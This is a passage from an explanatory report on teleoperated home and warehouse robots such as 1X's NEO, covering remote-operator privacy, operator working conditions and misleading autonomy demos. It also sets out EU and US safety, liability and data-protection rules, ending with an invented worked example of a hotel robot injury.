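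Recordings from paid work can justify an early loss, but only if they lead to later savings. With a 20% help rate, each robot-hour in the example costs about $17 more than having people pack the same orders. If the policy needs 10,000 robot-hours to reach a 4% help rate with 0.5% bad orders, the company loses about $170,000 at that rate, though the actual loss would be lower because the policy improves along the way. Each later robot-hour saves about $6.70 compared with packing by hand, so recovering the loss takes about 25,000 robot-hours. A fleet of 100 robots would need 250 hours each, while ten robots would need 2,500 hours each, more than a year of single-shift work.

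## Privacy, disclosure and legal duties

Remote help in a home also reduces the family's privacy, a loss the price doesn't reflect. While a supervisor who frees a stuck parcel sees boxes and a conveyor, one who helps with laundry sees a family's bedroom and may hear the family talking. The recording may become training data.

### What NEO's remote operators can see

1X advertises remote human help for its home robot, NEO. The product page, *NEO Home Robot*, describes the 66-pound humanoid as working "autonomously by default". For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can book an "Expert", a 1X employee who guides the robot remotely while it learns. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, so an absent owner could use it to watch a partner or a babysitter.

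NEO has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operator sees and hears through them. The Czech article SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that operators work in the United States and can connect only after the owner books a session and admits them by voice or in the app. Rings of light on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected, and according to BGR, the owner can end the session at any time.

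The owner's choices limit what operators see, but each leaves something open:

| The owner can | What remains |
|---|---|
| Refuse or end a session | NEO can't do chores it hasn't learned |
| Mark rooms as off limits | NEO can't clean those rooms by itself either |
| Have people blurred in the video | Letters, medicines and voices |
| Refuse to share data for training | Models already trained on earlier recordings |

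Blurring also has to work in every frame. If it missed 1% of the frames in a one-hour session, a person in view throughout would appear unblurred for a total of 36 seconds.

These promises come mainly from product pages and interviews. When orders opened in October 2025, 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) required buyers to consent to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). That policy covers the website, orders and job applications, but it doesn't mention the robot's video, microphones or remote operators. The terms leave further conditions to a sales contract that buyers see at purchase.

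Accounts differ on what early buyers must accept. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that they must agree to let employees see inside their homes, but TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes a company FAQ saying owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. SMARTmania's report suggests a way to reconcile these accounts. In it, Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, describes a kind of social contract under which early buyers provide data, while the company says the robot also works without it.

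It is unclear whether any customer had received a NEO by autumn 2026. *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised first deliveries in the United States in 2026 and elsewhere from 2027. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production but said the robots were going to its laboratory and internal home tests. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for private deliveries. The privacy controls have therefore had little or no testing by ordinary households.

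Early owners may need a lot of remote help. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that NEO completed no task on its own during the day a Wall Street Journal reporter spent with it in October 2025. SMARTmania describes an early press test in which folding one garment took two minutes under human control. At that speed, folding 30 garments would require a remote operator to control the robot in the owner's home for an hour.

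### The work of remote supervisors

In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times described the work of Fernando Flores at Encord, a San Francisco company that sells movement data to robot makers. Flores can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, and he says the repetition can cause discomfort. He deletes the attempts in which he spills, so his work produces clean demonstrations and few examples of recovery from a mistake.

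Encord charges customers up to $1,000 an hour for such data, but the report doesn't give the operators' pay. Some of the work has already moved to countries with lower wages. Tutor Intelligence runs a 100-robot training site in Massachusetts with ten remote operators in Boston and the rest in Mexico and the Philippines. Gatsby, a cleaning service in San Francisco, had an operator in Mexico clean an American home by controlling a humanoid robot. Encord's co-founder expects to move remote operation abroad or to the Midwest once the company has learned where robots typically fail.

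These are individual accounts, several of them from employers, and research on the health and pay of robot supervisors is scarce. The closest evidence comes from office work. Verena Biener and colleagues (2022) compared working a 40-hour week in a virtual-reality headset with working one at an ordinary desk. Their 16 participants reported more eye strain and frustration in the headset, and two people dropped out on the first day. Robot operators also move their arms for hours, so the study may understate their physical strain.

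Some safeguards for the public also affect the workers who supervise the robots. Short monitoring periods help both the supervisor and the people near the robot. Cameras that check a supervisor's attention protect bystanders but keep the supervisor under constant observation. An operator working in a private home may see a fall, a fight or a neglected child, and needs to know beforehand whom to call.

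### Knowing who is in control

Buyers need to know how much a robot does on its own because that determines what they are paying for, what remote help will cost and who will see their rooms. Bystanders need to know whether a person can see and hear them and whether that person can stop the robot.

Robot demonstrations often do not disclose how the robot is controlled. The NESS (2025), a blog, advises viewers to ask whether a robot is acting autonomously, replaying a programmed routine or following a remote operator. SMARTmania reports that people remotely controlled some of what Tesla's Optimus robots did as they served drinks and chatted with guests at an October 2024 event, and that Elon Musk did not mention this on stage.

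A video can mislead even if nobody touches the controls. Suppose a policy folds a shirt correctly in 20% of attempts. The chance of at least one good take in ten is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

If a video shows one of ten attempts, the caption "fully autonomous" would be true but would leave out the other nine. An honest caption would give the number of attempts, the playback speed and any human help.

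NEO's ear lights are a sensible signal for people who know what the colour means, but a visitor or a small child won't know. They also show only whether an expert is connected, not whether the robot is recording. The company could add a spoken announcement to tell guests when an expert joins. An opinion piece in The Robot Report proposes going further and selling NEO openly as a body for remote workers. That would remove most of the confusion about autonomy, but not the loss of privacy.

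The law deals with this problem indirectly. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has generally required companies to make it clear when people are interacting with an AI system. That rule was written for people who don't realize they are dealing with a machine, which leaves a gap for teleoperated robots, where people may not realize a human is in control. Consumer law in both the EU and the United States covers part of this gap by prohibiting misleading claims to buyers. In the EU, data protection law also requires the company to tell people who is collecting their data and why.

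### European rules for a machine that changes after sale

The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. Whether a general-purpose humanoid counts as a household appliance is debatable.

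The regulation is strictest for learning systems that perform safety functions. The European Parliament lists six categories of equipment that an independent body must assess before sale. Two of them cover machine learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, either as separate components or built into a machine.

A task policy that decides where to put a towel doesn't fall into these categories if a conventional scanner stops the arm near people, but a learned person detector that triggers the stop may. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stays fixed between updates, as most robot policies do. A developer who wants frequent updates has a legal reason, as well as engineering ones, to keep the safety functions outside the policy.

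Manufacturers' risk assessments must also cover hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended learning, and the control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space. The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. These records might not include the task policy, so a developer should log the policy's versions too. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* adds that manufacturers must protect machines against corruption, for example by an attacker.

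Customers who modify a machine will also have to assess the risk (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A business becomes the legal manufacturer if it makes a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that creates or increases a danger and requires new protective measures. An update that the original manufacturer planned and assessed would not normally count.

The regulation describes a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery. The function must give the supervisor a full and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert when a dangerous situation is developing. It may only let the supervisor stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. A person who steers the gripper to rescue a towel is doing more than this, so the manufacturer would presumably have to assess remote control as a separate mode. The machine must not operate when the supervisory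 function is inactive, so a humanoid that loses its connection needs a safe fallback.

The EU's AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. This is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must still write the new requirements, which must apply from 2 August 2028 and will cover topics including data governance, human oversight and incident reporting. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

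Perhaps few robots qualify as high-risk. The UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) gives two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component, or its failure must endanger people or property. Second, the machine must belong to a category that requires independent assessment, even if the manufacturer can opt out by following official standards. AI that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count. This is reasonable for a packing arm behind a scanner, but it leaves the quality of the task policy largely to the manufacturer, subject to the general safety requirements.

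### Liability when the software changes

The new EU Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

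Under the older rules, a manufacturer could argue that a product was sound when it left the factory. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. It also considers how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. These powers matter a great deal for robots because an injured visitor cannot inspect a neural network.

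In the United States, state law decides most injury claims. Manufacturers there can also be liable without proof of carelessness, and an injured person can sue for negligence, but the tests for a defect and how courts divide responsibility vary by state. These claims cover a faulty update inside a robot more clearly than a faulty program sold alone, because courts disagree about whether software by itself is a product.

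1X's pre-order terms limit the company's total liability to the $200 deposit "to the maximum extent legally permitted". The clause covers negligence, but the agreement only reserves a place on a waiting list. Even if the sales contract repeated the clause, it would bind only the customer, not an injured guest. Many states are also reluctant to enforce such limits when a consumer product injures its buyer. The EU directive doesn't allow manufacturers to contract out of liability to the injured person.

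### Recordings as personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), video or sound of an identifiable person is personal data. An owner who uses a robot privately may be exempt, but the company that receives the recordings isn't. It needs a legal basis for each purpose, so permission to use a recording to fix a jam doesn't automatically cover using it for training. If the company relies on consent, people must be free to refuse, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Valid consent is difficult to get in a warehouse, where staff can hardly refuse their employer.

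The owner can't consent for an adult guest. The company also has to inform guests. If it can't get their consent, it needs another legal basis or has to remove them from the recording. Images of medicines or a wheelchair may reveal health information, which has stronger protection. The company would probably have to formally assess the risks before it starts recording continuously in homes. If an operator in Mexico or the Philippines watches a European home, the rules for sending data abroad apply even if the recording stays on a European server.

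Deletion is technically difficult because, according to Kathleen McGee, a lawyer interviewed by TechRadar, it is virtually impossible to completely undo the effect of data on a trained model. A developer can still leave the recording out of later training. This works best if each round starts from a fixed base model, as in RECAP, and that base model was never trained on the recording. McGee also warns that stored recordings may become the subject of a search warrant or subpoena, which is a good reason to store only what training needs.

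US privacy law depends heavily on the state. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025, and reports that Sony couldn't sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric information. California and some other states require everyone's consent before a company records a confidential conversation. The main differences for a robot company are:

| | European Union | United States |
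|---|---|---|
| Safety before sale | Machinery Regulation from January 2027, or other product rules for some home robots | No equivalent general approval scheme; workplace rules and voluntary standards |
| Learned safety functions | Independent assessment if self-evolving | No equivalent federal requirement |
| Injury after an update | One directive, applied through national law | State product liability and negligence law |
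| Recordings | GDPR covers owners, guests and workers | State privacy, biometric and recording laws |
| Misleading claims of autonomy | Consumer law | Federal and state consumer law |

### One injury with three causes

In this invented example, a hotel in an EU country receives a wheeled robot in February 2027 to put towels on shelves. The manufacturer has approved arm speeds up to 1 m/s, with a scanner that stops the arm when anyone comes within 1.5 m. The hotel reduces this distance to 1 m because passing trolleys keep stopping the robot. The manual forbids the change, but the hotel can make it in the settings menu without seeing a warning.

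In May, the manufacturer sends out an update that raises the arm's speed from 0.5 to 1 m/s. With a scanner response of 0.1 seconds, braking at 2 m/s² and a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the formula for the minimum gap gives:

| Arm speed | Gap needed | Stops in time at 1.5 m? | Stops in time at 1 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.67 m | Yes | Yes |
| 1 m/s | 1.31 m | Yes | No |

A visitor opens the wrong door and walks towards the robot. The robot's software alerts a remote supervisor 5 seconds before she comes within 1 m, but does not stop the arm. The supervisor works for a contractor that has promised to respond within 3 seconds. He is busy with another robot and presses stop 7 seconds after the alert. By then the arm, still moving at about 0.35 m/s despite the scanner, has hit the visitor's hand and broken her wrist.

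Without the update, the hotel's change or the delay, the arm would have stopped in time. Each party would have to answer for something different:

| Party | What it answers for | Its best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The update, the menu that allowed 1 m and an arm that kept moving after the alert | The hotel ignored the manual |
| Supervision contractor | The late response and the supervisor's workload | The scanner, not a person, should have protected the visitor |
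| Hotel | The shorter distance and the unlocked door | The setting was safe until the update |

The manufacturer is in the weakest position. It controlled the update and could have checked each robot's scanner distance before releasing the update. It could also easily have foreseen that a customer might shorten an inconvenient safety distance. Nor should it have relied on the supervisor, since even attentive people often need several seconds to take control.

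The contractor would most likely be liable for negligence, including the supervisor's mistakes. It is uncertain whether remote help from a person could also count as part of the product under the directive. The hotel owes its visitors reasonable care. It might also legally become a manufacturer if its change counts as a substantial modification, though it is doubtful whether changing a menu setting would qualify.

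Suppose the damages are €20,000, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the manufacturer, 20% to the contractor and 30% to the hotel. If the robot was defective, the visitor can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, because the other parties' responsibility doesn't reduce its liability to her. The manufacturer can then seek €4,000 from the contractor and €6,000 from the hotel, as far as national law and their contracts allow. If the contractor is bankrupt, the manufacturer loses the €4,000. In a US state where each party pays only its own share, the visitor would lose it instead.

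All these claims depend on records of the policy version, the scanner setting, the alert and the supervisor's response. A claimant under the EU directive usually has three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a company that deletes its logs after a month could be unable to defend itself. Keeping every video for three years would be hard to justify under the GDPR. A better rule is to delete routine footage quickly and keep a short recording of each serious event, with its logs, under restricted access until the time for claims has passed.
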